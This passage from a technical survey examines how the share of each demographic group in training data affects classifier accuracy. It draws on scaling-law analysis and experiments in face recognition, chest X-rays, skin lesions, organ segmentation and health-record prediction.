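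With equal shares, the gap between the two groups' errors is exactly the 3-point difference between their floors. With the much larger dataset, the gap approaches 3 points even though the shares are still 90/10. To make the errors equal with 10,000 photographs, the hospital would have to give B about 85 percent of them. Both errors would then be about 7.2 percent, which is much worse for A than before. With a million photographs, B would need more than 99 percent of them.

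Under this law, B can also have a lower error with a smaller share of the data if it has more photographs. Its error is 11.3 percent with a 10 percent share of 10,000 photographs (1,000 of B) and 13.9 percent with a 50 percent share of 1,000 (500 of B). Adding photographs of A alone would reduce B's share without changing its error, or would lower its error if the second term were present.

### Which mix is best for the whole population?

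The error over a whole population is the average of the group errors weighted by prevalence, γ_g. If the size of the dataset is fixed, changing the mix affects only the first term of the law. The best mix is the one where moving a photograph's worth of data from one group to another brings no further gain, so one more photograph must be worth the same in every group. Its value is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)), where α_g is the group's share. Setting these values equal gives

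α_g ∝ (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

When groups differ only in prevalence, this becomes α_g ∝ γ_g^(1/(p+1)). With p = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. For a 10 percent minority, 0.1^(2/3) is 0.215 and 0.9^(2/3) is 0.932, so the minority's share should be 0.215/(0.215 + 0.932), or about 19 percent. At the hospital, where 30 percent of patients belong to group B, the best set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 362 of group B. That is between the 300 in a set with the same proportions as the patients and the 500 in a set with equal numbers from each group.

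*Representation Matters* proves that, under these conditions, every group of average size or smaller should get a share of the data at least equal to its prevalence. This is because a small group's first examples reduce its error quickly enough to outweigh its small weight in the average. A group that needs more data to learn should get a larger share still. If σ² were 4 for the 10 percent minority and 2 for the majority, the minority's best share would be about 27 percent. The floors don't affect the best mix, because no mix can change them.

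In the worked example, suppose B is 10 percent of the population. Raising B's share of the training data from 10 to 19 percent minimises the population's error, but lowers it by only 0.07 points. The error on B falls by 1.7 points, while the error on A rises by 0.1. A developer who watched only aggregate accuracy would hardly notice the change. Equalising the two groups' errors would require raising B's share to the 85 percent calculated earlier.

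### Tests on five datasets

*Representation Matters* tested these ideas on photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census records. Each training set was the size of the smaller group's collection, so the mix could range from all of one group to all of the other. The experiments repeated each mix ten times and measured the errors on separate test data.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Training set size | Fitted p for each group |
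|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Aged 55 or over, under 55 | 4,092 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads | The rating in a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate | At most secondary education, more | 3,897 | 0.14, 0.07 |
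| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 | 0.02, 0.21 |

On CIFAR-4, the population's error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set. On ISIC, the population's loss (one minus the AUC) rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20 percent. Between the extremes, as in the worked example, the population's results changed little on any of the five datasets, while results for individual groups could change considerably. The researchers also tried reweighting scarce groups during training, which helped most at extreme mixes but less than using a better mix.

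To fit the scaling law, they trained more models, varying both the total amount of data and the mix, for 1,240 runs per dataset. They also let the exponents differ between groups. On CIFAR-4, the term for total data was practically zero for both groups, so for a given number of animal photographs, adding vehicle photographs did little to improve accuracy on animals. On ISIC, data from younger patients helped little with older patients, but data from older patients did help with younger ones.

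Total data mattered more than own-group data on the other three datasets, with exponents of 0.37 to 0.63 for the total and 0.02 to 0.21 for the group's own data. A ninefold difference in count multiplies the own-group term by 2.8 with the exponent fitted for animals, but by only 1.2 with the one for history reviews. If these fits are roughly right, a small share is a serious handicap for animals and a minor one for history reviews, provided the group has some minimum presence in the data.

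Scarcity also tended to do more harm when the model received information about group membership. On the census data, for instance, errors on a group generally rose more steeply as it became scarcer in models that included the columns revealing a person's sex than in models that left them out. The blood-pressure example suggests this happens because a model that treats groups differently must learn those differences from each group's own data.

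### Why the fitted numbers are unreliable

The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the researchers warned against reading the individual parameters literally, because several very different sets of parameters could fit the same results. For animals in CIFAR-4, the estimate of τ was about 0.000000005, with a standard deviation of 1.8 million.

The floors are especially hard to estimate, because a curve that falls very slowly looks almost the same as a floor. For Goodreads, the fitted floor was 0.41 for history reviews and practically zero for fantasy. But the own-group term for fantasy has an exponent of only 0.02, so it behaves much like a floor, falling from about 0.33 to 0.31 as the number of fantasy reviews increases from 2,500 to 50,000. It would be wrong to conclude from these two estimates that enough data could eliminate the error on fantasy reviews but not on history reviews.

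Alloula and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted the law to a chest X-ray classifier. They estimated σ as 0.000 for one sex and 278 for the other, and the second estimate had a standard deviation of 647. They attributed this to performance not improving for either sex as its share grew, which left no clear curve to fit. They fitted straight lines instead. The lines were about twice as steep when fitted only to shares below 10 percent or above 90 percent, so the slopes across all shares understate how much a group's first few examples can matter.

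*Representation Matters* tests whether the law can guide data collection despite these problems. The researchers fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then used it to choose the mix for a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, aiming to minimise the error on whichever genre did worse. On average, the chosen mix beat both equal shares and the genres' natural proportions without raising the population's error. But the recommended share of history for a new set of 40,000 ranged from 0.002 to 82 percent across ten pilot samples.

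A search over all possible mixes found that the best share of history reviews for protecting the worse-served genre was between 1 and 7 percent, depending on the size of the training set. History made up 38 percent of the reviews in the population. The best share was much smaller because fantasy reviews were harder to predict and gained more from additional examples.

### When other groups' data do harm

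The scaling law assumes that adding data from one group never increases any group's error. Another experiment in *Representation Matters* contradicts this. The ISIC collection combines several studies, so the researchers removed one study at a time, retrained the classifier and tested it on each study's images. Removing a study usually made the classifier worse on that study's own images, as the law predicts. But removing studies with few malignant lesions sometimes improved results on studies with many.

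The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving it out raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. The number of training images from those studies stayed the same, but their share of the training set rose from 56 to 100 percent. This doesn't show that the larger share caused the improvement, because removing SONIC's benign images also raised the base rate of malignancy.

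Research on language models no longer treats all other data alike. These models learn from a mixture of sources, or domains, such as computer code, books and encyclopaedias. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares a formula that uses only a domain's own share with one that gives every domain a separate effect. The second formula predicted the loss on new mixtures more accurately for a model with 200 million parameters, because only some domains help a model learn another.

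*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes a reason why domains can also compete. In its theory, domains share basic skills, such as grammar, but differ in rarer, specialised ones. A model of limited size can learn only so many skills, and its capacity goes first to those that appear most often in the data. Raising one domain's share makes its specialised skills more frequent, so they take up capacity that would have gone to other domains' skills. The best mixture also gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn. Competition for capacity could also arise between groups of people. Adding data on group A would then make the model work less well for group B, but Dai and Zheng tested their theory only on text domains.

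Training one model on pooled data can sometimes widen the performance gap between two groups, even when each group supplies half the data. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) found this in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, which analysed ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. They compared the shared model's gap with the gap between two models, each trained on a single group. Stopping the training early or adjusting the penalty on large coefficients could reduce the effect without changing the data.

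### Can unequal shares give equal accuracy?

*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) studies an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each group is a cloud of points with its own labelling rule, and a single linear classifier classifies both groups. When the clouds are equally spread out and otherwise alike, the classifier is less accurate for the smaller group, and the gap disappears when the groups have equal shares. The hypothesis holds in this symmetrical case, and it can hold even if both groups follow the same labelling rule, particularly when data are scarce.

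The result changes if one cloud is more spread out than the other. Equal shares then produce unequal accuracy, and a group with only 10 percent of the data can have the higher accuracy if its points vary less, because a compact group needs fewer examples to cover it. *Bias in Motion* (2024) reports a related imbalance in an image experiment, where the group with darker pictures needed a larger share of the data to match the brighter group's error.

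Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also asked whether the smaller group would do better with a classifier trained only on its own examples. When the two groups' labelling rules were similar and the dataset was not too small, a group with 10 percent of the data did better with the shared classifier, because losing the other group's examples would have hurt it more than its small share did.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by departing from equal shares. Their mathematical model has four groups, like photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water and land. They compared 117,649 training mixes by their accuracy, averaged equally over the groups. Equal shares gave 92.1 percent, but a tenth of the mixes, including some far from equal, reached at least 91.8 percent. A developer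 who found photographs of waterbirds on land expensive to collect could therefore stop well short of equal numbers and lose almost no average accuracy.

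## What happens in face recognition when the training mix is changed?

In face recognition, leaving a group out of the training data usually makes a network much less accurate for that group, but giving every group an equal share seldom makes the network equally accurate for all of them. Several academic teams have trained their own networks and varied which faces were in the training data, whereas NIST tested finished algorithms.

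### Verification and identification

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification means comparing two photographs, as a phone does before it unlocks. Identification means searching a gallery for a person, as police do when they compare a security camera still with a collection of mugshots.

Both tasks differ from labelling a face male or female. A gender classifier chooses between two labels and sees many examples of each during training, whereas a face recognition network usually has to recognise people who were not in its training set. The network is first trained to tell apart the thousands of people in that set. The developers then remove the layer used to identify those people and keep the rest, which turns any face into a list of numbers. The similarity score for two faces measures how close their lists are. Photographs of a group are therefore useful if they help the network learn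 features that distinguish other members of the group. Some of those features also distinguish members of other groups, so a group can benefit from photographs of people outside it.

### Varying the share of women

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained networks on sets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent female, keeping the number of people and photographs constant. They used two collections of web photographs and three loss functions, which are formulas for scoring a network's mistakes during training. The table shows results for the most accurate combination of collection and loss function, tested on mugshot-style photographs of white people. Accuracy is the percentage of same-person pairs that the network accepts as a match when it also accepts 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

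| Women's share of the training set | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.94% | 99.50% | 4.56 points |
| 25% | 96.51% | 99.21% | 2.70 points |
| 50% | 97.45% | 99.24% | 1.79 points |
| 75% | 97.57% | 98.59% | 1.02 points |
| 100% | 97.71% | 90.91% | −6.80 points |

Raising women's share of the training data improved accuracy on women, with the diminishing returns that learning theory predicts. Going from 0 to 25 percent women removed almost a third of the errors on women, while going from 75 to 100 percent removed hardly any. Equal shares did not produce equal accuracy, and of the five mixes, the one with 75 percent women gave the smallest accuracy gap between men and women on all four test sets. According to the paper's abstract, more male images minimise the gap, but its tables and conclusion show the opposite. Going from 50 to 75 percent women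 narrowed the gap in the table mainly by making the network worse on men.

The results were less consistent for the other combinations. Training on men alone gave the best accuracy on men in 20 of 24 comparisons, but training on women alone gave the best accuracy on women in only 6. Accuracy on women was often higher when the training set included some men.

Albiero and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates share from count. They randomly removed men from the larger collection, which had 22,499 women and 59,563 men, until the numbers were equal. This raised women's share of the photographs from about a third to a half without adding or removing any women. With the most accurate loss function, accuracy on women fell in three of the four tests. This fits the term for total data in the scaling law, since photographs of men had evidently helped the network recognize women. With a simpler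 loss function, removing the men raised accuracy on both sexes. Men can't have gained from a larger share, because both their share and their count had fallen.

### Varying the racial mix

Most experiments on race use BUPT-Balancedface, a training collection with 7,000 celebrities in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The labels are based on nationality and Face++'s software, so they are rough. The matching test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has the same number of photograph pairs from each group.

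In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Accuracy was more even across groups with a set that was 30 percent African and 23.3 percent each other group than with one split equally among the four groups, though average accuracy was about 75 percent for both. The two sets differed by only 250 people, with African people replacing about 83 people from each of the other groups.

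This result is evidence against the idea that equal shares produce equal accuracy, but not against the claim that a group's share affects its accuracy. The researchers measured evenness by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which also falls when accuracy drops for the best-served group. Accuracy was most even when the training mix was 25 percent African and 75 percent Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces. Average accuracy was highest with 75 percent African and 25 percent Caucasian faces.

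Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained 16 networks. Fifteen used every possible combination of the four BUPT groups, with about 300,000 photographs per group, so adding a group also enlarged the training set. These are some of the results on RFW:

| Group tested | Trained on all four groups | Trained on the other three | Trained on this group alone |
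|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9% | 83.1% | 89.8% |
| Asian | 94.4% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| Caucasian | 97.0% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Indian | 95.5% | 92.1% | 88.4% |

Leaving out African faces lowered accuracy on them by almost 12 points. The smaller training set cannot account for much of this, because accuracy on each of the other groups fell by only about one point. *Frequency Matters* (2025) reports a similar fall, from 92.9 to 80.3 percent. It also reports that leaving out Caucasian faces reduced the measured bias, but that accuracy on those faces dropped sharply.

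The effect was much smaller for Indian faces. A network trained without any Indian faces was more accurate on them than a network trained only on Indian faces, presumably because it had learned from over three times as many photographs. For African faces, the network trained only on that group was more accurate than the one trained without it. Allocation sensitivity can therefore differ greatly between groups, even within one collection.

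Kolla and Savadamuthu trained the sixteenth network on MS1MV3, a collection of about 5 million photographs that is 76.3 percent Caucasian, 14.5 percent African, 6.6 percent Asian and 2.6 percent Indian. This network was more accurate on every group than the one trained on all of BUPT, the balanced collection. Indian faces had the smallest share of the data but the second-highest accuracy, 97.3 percent. The standard deviations of the four groups' accuracies were almost the same for the two networks, at 1.16 and 1.13 points. But the MS1MV3 network made 3.7 times as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones, compared with 1.9 times for the BUPT network. A developer could therefore use the standard deviations as evidence that balance makes no difference, or the error ratios as evidence that it halves the disparity.

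Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up only 1.6 percent of the African faces in the RFW test, compared with 26 to 32 percent in the other groups. Networks tend to be less accurate on women, so the test probably underestimates their error rate on African faces.

### Adding one group at a time

A company that finds its product works badly for some people is more likely to add data than to swap one group's photographs for another's. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, simulated this by starting with people from one group and adding people in steps, from the same group or another. They used three datasets and three kinds of network, and measured the AUC for distinguishing pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people. Adding people from another group raises both the total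 and that group's share, but comparing equal additions from different groups shows whether it matters whose photographs are added.

The choice of which group's data to add mattered most for the group with the lowest initial AUC, which in all three collections gained significantly more from its own data than from any other group's. Adding one group's data never reduced accuracy for another, which suggests that the networks had enough capacity for both. In BUPT, however, adding Caucasian faces widened the gaps between groups even when the original training set had none, because the network was already most accurate on those faces. An auditor trying to narrow the gaps by adding data from the scarcest group would therefore have chosen the wrong group.

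Beyond the worst-served group, the results depended on the dataset. In VMER, every group gained most from its own data. In BUPT, African and Caucasian faces were the most useful additions for all four groups, including Asian and Indian people. Gwilliam and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian people better than one trained on Asian faces.

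That would be a striking exception to the hypothesis, but it may come from how the researchers prepared the photographs. Kolla and Savadamuthu used the same training collection and RFW, and they cropped and aligned every face. Among their single-group networks, the one trained on a group's own data worked best for that group. Gwilliam and colleagues noted that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in their training photographs than in their test photographs, which could have made those faces less useful for training. Hong and colleagues still found the pattern after controlling for face size, so face size cannot be the whole explanation. But they built on Gwilliam and colleagues' code and may have inherited some other mismatch.

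In VMER, the advantage of adding a group's own faces rather than another group's shrank when the network had already been trained on many people from that group. VMER had only 24 test subjects per group, and BFW, the smallest collection, had 20, so small differences in their results are unreliable.

### People, photographs and the gallery

A training set with equal numbers of women and men can still have twice as many photographs of each man, so a developer who wants to balance it has to decide whether to count people or photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per race and 10 photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs of one race, using either five more photographs of each person of that race already in the set or photographs of 1,250 new people. Both methods raised the race's share of the photographs from a quarter to a third, but only adding new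 people raised its share of the people. Adding photographs of the existing people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison.

In face identification, the gallery can be unbalanced as well as the training set. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, varied each kind of imbalance separately, using photographs of celebrities. They counted an identification as correct if the closest photograph in the gallery showed the same person. The table gives one network's accuracy on women. The rows use different training sets and galleries, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

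| What the researchers varied | Women 20% | Women 50% | Women 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the training set | 88.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Photographs per person in the training set | 75.3% | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| People in the gallery | 95.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Photographs per person in the gallery | 85.5% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| People in both | 92.5% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| Photographs per person in both | 48.3% | 84.8% | 85.9% |

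As NIST's results suggested, accuracy on women fell when they made up a larger share of the people in the gallery. Accuracy rose when there were more photographs of each woman, because each photograph was another chance of a correct match. When only 20 percent of the photographs in both the training set and the gallery were of women, the network correctly identified fewer than half of the women, compared with 92.2 percent of the men.

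Part of the training effect came from a common setting that shows every person to the network equally often, even when that means repeating a few photographs many times. When the researchers turned this setting off, uneven numbers of photographs per person had about the same effect on this network as uneven numbers of people. The effects of the gallery did not depend on the setting.

These opposing effects can hide a problem when developers split one collection at random, because the training set and the gallery then have the same mix. When women were 20 percent of the people in training, the network's error rate was 2.33 times as high for women as for men on an evenly divided gallery. On a gallery that was also 20 percent women, the ratio was 1.69, almost the same as when both the training set and the gallery had equal numbers of women and men.

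Closing the accuracy gap between men and women on an evenly split gallery took a training set of about 90 percent women. As in Albiero and colleagues' experiment, this did little for women. Compared with training on equal numbers of women and men, accuracy on women went from 89.7 to 89.4 percent, while accuracy on men fell from 93.6 to 90.2 percent. A developer who chose the mix only by the size of the gap would have picked a network that was less accurate for both groups.

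### What should developers balance?

The photographs themselves may explain some of these gaps. Cherepanova and colleagues found that even untrained networks with random weights identified men more accurately than women in an evenly divided gallery. Imbalanced training data could not have caused that difference.

Hairstyles may partly explain why women have a higher false negative rate. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two American universities, describes a collection of mugshots in which the face fills 25 to 45 percent of the picture for most women and 45 to 70 percent for most men. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face. When researchers masked the pictures and selected photographs of men with a similar visible face area, women's false negative rate fell to the same level as men's or slightly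 below it, among both Black and white people. The researchers did not retrain the network, which had learned from mostly male pictures, so women's small share of the training data wasn't enough to produce a gap in false negatives once the test photographs were comparable.

Women's false positive rate remained higher. The review attributes this to women's faces being more alike than men's, but the researchers measured that likeness with the same network, so its training may have contributed to the measured likeness. Under-representation explains at most part of the difference. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* that the overall accuracy gap persisted after training on equal numbers of women and men.

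Balancing the data by skin tone looks less promising. The review describes a study of African American men in which the pairs most likely to cause false matches had about the same range of skin tones as ordinary pairs. This does not rule out an effect of skin tone on other errors, or in photographs with worse lighting.

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that test sets should balance image quality, head pose and brightness rather than the number of people. In verification, similarity scores were practically the same whether they used 200 people with 15 photographs each or 50 people with 25 each. They then removed photographs from a large collection if the image was blurred or badly lit, the face was turned to the side, or the name was wrong. With the threshold set by white men's false positive rate, the rate for Asian women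 fell from 27 times that of white men to 16 times, while the rate for Black women fell only from 31 times to 30. Poor photographs and wrong labels thus seem to explain much of the disparity for Asian women but almost none of it for Black women.

Large gaps also remained on a test set where each group had the same number of people and photographs, and similar image quality. Across five existing networks, the true positive rate was on average 15 points lower for Asian women than for white men. The networks did best on Indian faces and worst on Asian ones. Three of them were trained on a dataset related to MS1MV3, in which Indian people have the smallest share. If the two datasets have a similar make-up, neither image quality nor share of the training data explains this ranking.

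Matching visible face area worked less well on these everyday photographs than on mugshots. It reduced the difference between women's and men's same-person scores by about a quarter on average, but did not help for Indian people. Removing bearded men made the difference larger again.

Wu and Bowyer's argument is about test sets, and Kolla and Savadamuthu apply a similar idea to training. An automatic scoring program rated BUPT's African training photographs highest in quality and its Asian ones lowest. The network trained only on African faces also recognised each other group better than any network except the one trained on that group. Four groups are too few to show that image quality was the cause, and the scoring program may be biased. When the African photographs were removed, results fell by 12 points for African faces and by about one point for every other group. Image quality can't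 explain that difference. If it were the main reason those photographs were useful, the other groups should have lost more.

Balancing image quality makes comparisons between groups fairer, but headcount can still matter. Wu and Bowyer limit their claim about headcount to verification and note that the numbers of people and photographs affect identification. A test set with only well-lit, front-facing photographs makes groups easier to compare, but a training set also needs photographs of turned heads so that the network learns to handle them.

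### Continuous labels and synthetic faces

Recent studies have refined the idea of balance but have not shown that equal numbers of people per group are enough to close the gaps between groups. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) proposes replacing a few fixed ethnic groups with continuous scores, since two people with the same label can look very different. It reports that removing people from the training set according to these scores has advantages over removing them at random. Researchers are still looking for training methods that reduce the gaps in networks trained on BUPT's equal groups, as in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

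Developers can generate as many synthetic people and photographs as each group needs, but the generators are usually trained on real photographs and may reproduce their biases. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic training sets, found that networks were always most accurate on Caucasian faces in RFW, whether trained on real or synthetic data. Those trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African people, while those trained on real faces did worst on Asian people. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) also reports a significantly larger gap between the best- and worst-served groups after synthetic training. One of its two test sets was Wu and Bowyer's, so differences in image quality are unlikely to be the only cause.

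*SynthFaces* (2026) reports that a synthetic training set designed to be balanced gave the most even error rates of the sets compared. The network trained on it averaged only 76.4 percent accuracy on five standard verification tests, where guessing would score 50 percent. The paper attributes the low accuracy to an early stage of training. Until the network improves, its even error rates are weak evidence for balancing the data, because the ratio between groups' error rates approaches one as accuracy for every group approaches chance.

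## What happens in medical and tabular classifiers when the training mix is changed?

In medicine, changing the training mix clearly affects some classifiers and hardly affects others. The effect can depend on the disease, the dataset and the attribute that defines the groups. The results also differ partly because several experiments changed other things besides a group's share or had too few test patients to detect a moderate effect.

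### Sex and chest X-rays

The best-known medical evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest conditions in X-rays from NIH Chest-XRay14, a public collection of 112,120 images. They used training sets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent female and tested the networks on men and women separately. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each containing 48,568 images.

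Networks trained only on X-rays of men did worse on women than networks trained only on X-rays of women, and the reverse held for men. The pattern held for three types of network and in CheXpert, a second large X-ray collection. Even when one sex supplied 25 percent of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal shares. Raising a sex's share from 50 to 100 percent brought no significant gain, so equal shares gave each sex about the best result available.

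The paper plots the AUCs, but its text reports only whether the differences were statistically significant. That doesn't tell us much about their size. The 20 splits reuse the same X-rays, so they are not independent experiments, and even a small drop could be statistically significant. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiment on the same collection, removing every woman from the training data widened the gap in true positive rates by five percentage points, which gives a rough sense of scale.

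Vethman and colleagues object that Larrazabal and colleagues did not separate the effect of a group's share from differences in how common each disease is. But Larrazabal and colleagues report that their male and female sets contained the same number of images of each condition, so the base rates should have stayed the same as the mix changed. The sick men and sick women could still have differed in other ways, such as age, disease severity or the number of X-rays per patient.

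In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained a separate classifier for each disease on sets of X-rays from the NIH collection that were 0, 50 or 100 percent female, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women. Some patients in the collection have one X-ray and others have as many as 184, so a few people can dominate the training. The labels are also unreliable, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and could read "no change from previous" as a clean result. The researchers therefore used one X-ray per patient, choosing one with a disease label where possible.

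For some diseases, the mix of men and women in the training set strongly affected the results. But for most combinations of disease and dataset, the classifier did not always do better on the sex that made up most of the training set, as it should have if unequal shares were the only cause of the gaps. In the NIH collection, the classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) did better on men even when it had trained only on women. In CheXpert, it did better on women.

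To test the proposal that breast tissue causes the gaps by obscuring the lungs, Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two-fifths out of every image. The gaps remained. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on equal numbers of men and women from one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the classifier was trained on.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) identifies chest drains as a possible cause of such gaps. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. In both collections, classifiers did worse on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. If drains were more common among the men with pneumothorax than the women with it in a test set, the classifier would seem better at detecting pneumothorax in men, whatever the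 training mix.

Alloula and colleagues cite work by Weng and colleagues as evidence that performance on women can stay flat, or even fall, as women's share of the training data rises. Weng and colleagues themselves conclude that share influences performance but does not fully explain the gaps. A gap that persists in every training mix is evidence that share does not fully explain it, but not that share has no effect.

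### Organs in abdominal scans

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found cases where a model worked better for a group when none of its training data came from that group. The task was segmentation, which means outlining an organ on a scan, so the results bear on classifiers only indirectly. They trained one model only on men's CT scans and another only on the same number of women's scans, using two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS.

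The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the percentage change in this score when the model learned from data on the other sex instead of the patients' own. The hypothesis predicts that every change will be negative.

| Organ | Women, TotalSegmentator | Men, TotalSegmentator | Women, AMOS | Men, AMOS |
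|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | +3.57 | −5.94 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Left kidney | +2.45 | −6.17 | +1.25 | −0.42 |
| Liver | +1.61 | −0.67 | −2.63 | −0.23 |
| Pancreas | +4.15 | −2.79 | +1.40 | −1.64 |

The model trained on men always worked better for men, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also worked better for women, except on the liver in AMOS. Many of these differences are small and could be chance. The difference for women's left kidneys in AMOS was statistically significant, and a second measure, based on the distance between the two outlines, showed a much larger effect there, with about four times as much error when the model was trained on women.

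The men's scans may have been better training material. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volumes varied more among the men in the training set (a standard deviation of 80 millilitres) than among the women (69 millilitres), and Čevora and colleagues suggest that this variety helped the model with both sexes. The experiment didn't include mixed training sets, so it can't show whether the model would have worked even better for women if trained on, say, equal numbers of each sex.

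### Skin lesions by sex and age

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment on medical images, reported in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They built seven training sets from the ISIC collection, with 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 or 100 percent women. Each had 3,528 images, half of them malignant, and the same balance of patients above and below 60. The test sets had 1,264 images, divided equally by sex and diagnosis.

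The standard network did better on men when men supplied at least 75 percent of the training images. It did about equally well on both sexes when the shares were equal and when women supplied 75 or 95 percent. It did better on women only when the training set included no men. A 5 percent share, or about 176 images, was therefore enough for the network to work as well for men as for women, but women with a 5 percent share were clearly worse off. The researchers conclude that gaps between the sexes arise mainly from imbalanced data, but imbalance alone can't explain why the same small share hurt one sex and not the other.

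The effect of sex may also shrink as datasets grow, because even a small share of a large dataset can contain thousands of examples. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 test of a commercial skin-cancer network. The network was trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, but showed no significant difference between the sexes.

The same researchers also varied the mix of patients' ages in the training data, which changed the ranking much less. The networks did best on patients aged 50 or under and worst on those over 80, whether the youngest group supplied 35 percent or 5 percent of the training images. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes make lesions on older skin harder to read.

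A weakness of the age experiment is that two of its training sets had about the same number of images of people over 80. This group supplied 35 percent of the 2,348 images in the mostly older set and 20 percent of the 4,120 in the evenly divided set, or about 820 in each. If the classifier worked no better for them when trained on the mostly older set, that would not show that more images of older patients are useless.

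Equal shares of the training data can also leave a performance gap between the sexes. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports such a gap, and Raumanns and colleagues note that the network was trained on equal numbers of women and men.

### Predicting disease from health records

Vethman and colleagues used tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) from Lifelines, a long-running study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. They used about 140 facts about each participant, such as measurements and survey answers, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease in the following years. Only 1.02 percent developed diabetes and 2.36 percent developed cardiovascular disease.

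Their method has four steps. Suppose a study has 60,900 women, of whom 900 later fall ill, and 30,600 men, of whom 600 do.

1. Equalise the groups. The researchers randomly discard women until 600 who fell ill and 30,000 who stayed healthy remain, the same numbers as for men.
2. Divide the data into three parts. Each part serves once as the test set while the other two supply the training data. A test set has 200 ill and 10,000 healthy people of each sex.
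3. Vary the training mix. Every training set has 400 ill and 20,000 healthy people, but women's share runs from 0 to 100 percent. At 10 percent, it includes 40 ill and 2,000 healthy women.
4. Test each model on women and men separately, and on a mixed group with the study's original proportions.

Since the first step discards so many people, the researchers repeated the procedure 20 times with different random selections. They then plotted AUC against the group's share of the training data, with a line for each group, and called this a representation association plot. Sloping lines show that AUC changes with share, while flat lines that are far apart show a gap between groups that share does not explain.

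For cardiovascular disease, the AUC lines for people over and under 50 crossed as the training mix changed. The AUC for older people rose until they made up about half of the training data, then levelled off. The AUC for younger people held steady until older people passed 60 percent, then fell. The researchers conclude that the ideal training set would have 50 to 60 percent older people. This target applies only to training sets of the size they used.

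Changing the mix of sexes or education levels in the training data did not affect how well the model predicted cardiovascular disease for each group. It predicted the disease better for one sex than the other, and the gap by education was slightly smaller. For diabetes, AUC was similar for men and women across the training mixes. It was higher for people with a university-level education than for others in every mix, and was about 0.96 for younger people compared with 0.94 for older people. According to the paper's abstract, better age representation may reduce disparities. The abstract does not limit this claim to one disease, but the results support it only for cardiovascular disease.

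The second type of plot, the representation expansion plot, shows what happens when researchers add people instead of swapping them. Its two horizontal axes show how much data each group supplies, and the height of the surface shows the AUC for one of the groups. Each group keeps its natural base rate, as it would if a hospital recruited more patients. The surface rises along a group's axis if adding that group's data helps, stays flat if it makes no difference, and falls if it does harm.

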